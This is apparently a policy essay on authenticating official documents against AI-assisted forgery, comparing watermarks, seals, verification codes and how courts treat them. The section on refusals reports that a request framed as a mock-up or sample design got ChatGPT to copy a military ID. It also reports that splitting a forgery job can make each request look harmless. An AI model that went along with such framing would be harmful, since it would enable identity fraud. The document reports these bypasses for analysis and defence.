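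A mark is useful only if it reaches the recipient. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes AI watermarks as "functionally opposite" to digital signatures. A signature should break when somebody alters the document, whereas an AI watermark should remain detectable. The table shows how ordinary handling affects a mark when nobody is trying to remove it.

| Mark | Pasting the text into a message | Re-saving in another program | Filling in a form | Printing | Retyping |
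|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible AI label | Stays if someone copies it too | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays if the typist includes it |
| Ordinary metadata | Lost | Often lost | Usually stays | Lost | Lost |
| Content Credentials in a file | Lost | Lost, or the check fails | The check fails, unless the software adds a new record | Lost | Lost |
| Watermark in the wording | Stays in long passages | Stays | Stays in the form's instructions, not in the answers | Stays, but needs an accurate scan | Stays |
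| Watermark in a picture of the page | Lost | Usually stays | Usually stays | Uncertain | Lost |
| Electronic seal on a PDF | Lost | Usually lost | Stays valid if the issuer allowed form filling | Lost | Lost |
| Printed barcode with a signature | Lost, unless someone copies the barcode | Stays | Stays, but does not protect the answers | Stays | Lost |
| Verification code | Stays if someone copies it too | Stays | Stays, but leads to the blank form | Stays | Stays if the typist includes it |

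Access Now's *Watermarking generative AI* warns that copying and pasting text easily removes cryptographic marks. This is true of signed records, but a watermark in the wording is the most durable mark in the table. It is also the least useful for checking an account number, because the watermark remains even if someone changes the number.

The verification code is nearly as durable, and looking it up would reveal the changed number. The printed barcode and the code complement each other because the barcode can be checked without a connection and the code without a camera.

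### Why a bystander's video is different

A tax office has a list of the letters it has sent, so it can say "we did not send this". Nobody can say with the same authority that a stranger's video of an explosion is fake, because no office has a list of all the explosions that people have really filmed.

The camera is the closest thing the video has to an issuer. Kherraz wants to sign video at the sensor because C2PA leaves viewers to decide whether they trust the signer, which does not help when they have never heard of the person who made the video. But a camera's signature is weaker evidence than a tax office's. A Nikon camera signed a picture of a flying pug, and Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results unless manufacturers build in secure hardware.

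Many real recordings will never have a signature. WITNESS, the human rights organisation, expected in 2025 that a significant part of online content would always lack traceable provenance. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines platforms that give priority to content with a verified origin. Such a system would rank a real but unsigned video of a police beating below signed content. Marks on synthetic content therefore deserve a larger role for recordings of events, because marks on real recordings cannot cover them all. An authority, by contrast, can aim to seal every letter it sends, which would make a missing seal a good reason for suspicion.

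Kherraz draws a different conclusion about text, suggesting that AI watermarking research belongs there because no sensor captures words. That is reasonable for a student's essay or an anonymous comment, but an official letter has an issuer that can authenticate it.

### What AI companies can add

The million-letter example shows how much a mark helps someone who does not know whether a letter is genuine. Investigators often start with letters they already know are forgeries, so it does not matter to them that only a tiny share of flagged letters are forged. Of the 1,000 forgeries that failed the seal check, 400 came from AI tools that mark their text, and about 200 of those still carry a mark. Each mark can point investigators to a company that may have records of the account that requested the text.

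Colour laser printers have helped investigators in a similar way for decades. Many print a grid of tiny yellow dots on every page, which manufacturers added to help governments trace counterfeiters. In 2005 researchers decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they recorded the date, time and printer's serial number. Nobody uses the dots to decide whether a letter came from the tax office, because the tax office's printer may add them to genuine letters too.

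Marks can also help measure how common AI forgeries are. Susser and colleagues compare this with testing wastewater, which shows how widespread a disease is without diagnosing anyone. A tax authority could run all reported forgeries through the detectors and see whether the share with marks is rising. This would give only a lower bound on AI use, since many marks disappear, but it would improve on current statistics, which do not separate AI forgeries from others.

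Another good reply to the case for seals is that many issuers have none, and forgers may start to target those issuers. Suppose a village council has no seal and never uses AI. Of 10,000 letters in its name, 100 are forgeries, and 20 of these carry a surviving mark from an AI tool. With a 1% false alarm rate, the detectors also flag 99 genuine letters, so about one flagged letter in six is a forgery. That is much better than 1.3%, but the recipient would still need to call the council to find out whether a flagged letter is genuine.

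Marks help most when a forger generates a picture of the document. A bank that finds an image generator's watermark in a customer's photograph of an identity card should look more closely. An innocent edit could have left the watermark, but the bank can easily ask the customer for another photograph.

### Refusing to draw the document

AI companies can also set their tools to refuse to draw passports, identity cards and official seals. Most public evidence on how well this works comes from individual cases. In 2025, the South Korean security company Genians examined forged military identity cards from the North Korean group Kimsuky. It reported that ChatGPT would refuse to copy such a card, but that a user could get around this by presenting the request as a mock-up or sample design.

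Researchers have had little trouble either. Vinogradov obtained identity documents from several public generators, and apparently no refusal stopped the work, though an examiner could spot flaws in the results. Das and colleagues show that AI can extract a blank template from a picture of an identity card and then fill in new details. Splitting the job could make each request look harmless. They also find that generators still have difficulty with the fixed typefaces and dense text of identity cards, so for now some of the protection comes from the tools' technical limits.

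Banknotes show that building refusal into tools can work under favourable conditions. Many colour copiers refuse to copy notes that carry a certain pattern of small rings, which the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified in 2002. Since 2003, Adobe Photoshop has included software, supplied by a group of central banks, that recognises many notes and blocks work on them. Conditions were favourable because a few central banks could agree on the patterns and a few manufacturers could build in the detection.

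A copier can refuse to copy a banknote because it recognises a pattern the central bank put there, so the refusal depends on the issuer. Governments could put a similar pattern on identity cards and certificates, and AI companies could agree not to edit any picture that contains it. The rule would have to allow reading and translation, or it would stop people from getting help with their own documents. It would not affect open-weight models on a forger's computer, and it would not work for the text of an ordinary tax demand, because the wording has nothing distinctive for a generator to recognise.

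### Who pays

Marking costs AI companies money and may lose them customers. Fábrega and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024 partly because it might reduce use, and they doubt companies will add marks without outside pressure. The EU has since applied that pressure, though the European Commission's guidelines let companies consider the cost of a marking method.

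The issuer pays for seals, but they mostly protect other people. Suppose a seal costs one cent per letter, a forged demand asks for 420 euros, and one recipient in twenty would pay it. Sealing a million letters costs 10,000 euros. If recipients check 10% of letters, they avoid losses of 21,000 euros (1,000 forgeries × 1/20 × 420 euros). If they check 1%, they avoid only 2,100 euros, and the seals cost more than they save. These numbers are again invented, but a tax office that considers only its own budget will tend to do too little, because the savings go to taxpayers.

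The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that early systems may soon become obsolete and suggests that organisations could begin with critical content. For a tax authority, that probably means sealing demands for payment before newsletters. The authority must then tell people exactly which letters have seals, because a missing seal is weak evidence of forgery if only some of its mail is sealed.

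### Leaked documents and whistleblowers

A seal also works against the issuer when a memo leaks, because a journalist can check the signature and the ministry can no longer plausibly call the memo a fake. This happened with email in 2016, when WikiLeaks published the emails of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and outsiders confirmed many of them with the signatures that mail servers had added automatically. The cryptographer Matthew Green later urged Google to publish its old signing keys, so that anyone could forge the signature on an old email and signatures would no longer authenticate stolen ones.

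A ministry can avoid this by sealing only what it publishes. But if people come to expect genuine documents to have a seal, officials can dismiss an authentic leaked draft because it has none. Journalists would then have to confirm the draft as they do now, through other sources and details that an outsider could not know.

If every copy of a document has its own verification code, a reporter who looks up the code tells the ministry which copy leaked, which could expose the source. A seal that works offline and is identical on every copy avoids this. Printer dots carry a similar risk. In 2017 The Intercept published scans of a secret US intelligence report, and outsiders read the printer's serial number and the time of printing from the dots. The FBI said it had identified the source, Reality Winner, by other means, using a list of the six people who had printed the report and emails on a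 work computer.

Signed photographs raise the same worry. If a clerk photographs a memo with a phone that signs its pictures, anyone who finds other pictures signed with the same key could work out who took it. Kherraz suggests giving each device a set of keys and using one at random. Microsoft has released a prototype that hides the signer's identity while keeping the signature verifiable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests that a news organisation could vouch for an anonymous source's material, but this weakens the claim because readers then have to trust the newsroom.

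Civil liberties groups are divided on whether such safeguards are enough. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026) examines how these systems could expose journalists and human rights defenders, and treats the danger as one that rules and design can limit. The American Civil Liberties Union, in *Attempts at a Technological Solution To Disinformation*, expects authentication schemes to do more harm than good. It objects to requirements that would cover everybody's cameras and editing software, whereas a rule that a tax office must seal its own letters does not require citizens to sign anything.

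### In court

Courts have long relied on the issuer to authenticate official records. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that presents a document normally has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Rule 902 waives this requirement for a public document with an official seal and signature, and for a copy that the responsible official has certified. The opponent can still argue that the document is forged. The drafters' notes justify the exception for seals partly because forgery is a crime and fairly easy to detect. AI tools make forgery harder to detect by looking at the seal, but not by asking the issuing office.

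Under German law, a document that appears to come from a domestic public authority is presumed genuine, and a court that has doubts can ask the authority. Qualified electronic seals carry a similar presumption throughout the EU. Since 2017, US federal evidence rules have let a qualified person certify an electronic copy in writing, typically by comparing its hash with the original's.

An AI-origin mark is much weaker evidence in court. Fábrega and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn to forge most watermarks, so a mark does not prove that a company's system made an image. A company also cannot use its watermark to prove that its system did make an image, because somebody can construct a key that fits any given image. A court would want the company's logs as well.

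In 2025 the committee that drafts the US evidence rules considered a special test for deepfakes and kept it in reserve. A party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence that generative AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The test would not cover a summons forged in a word processor, but it might cover a genuine one that a court clerk drafted with a chatbot if the opponent found a watermark. The court could still confirm the genuine summons from its own records.
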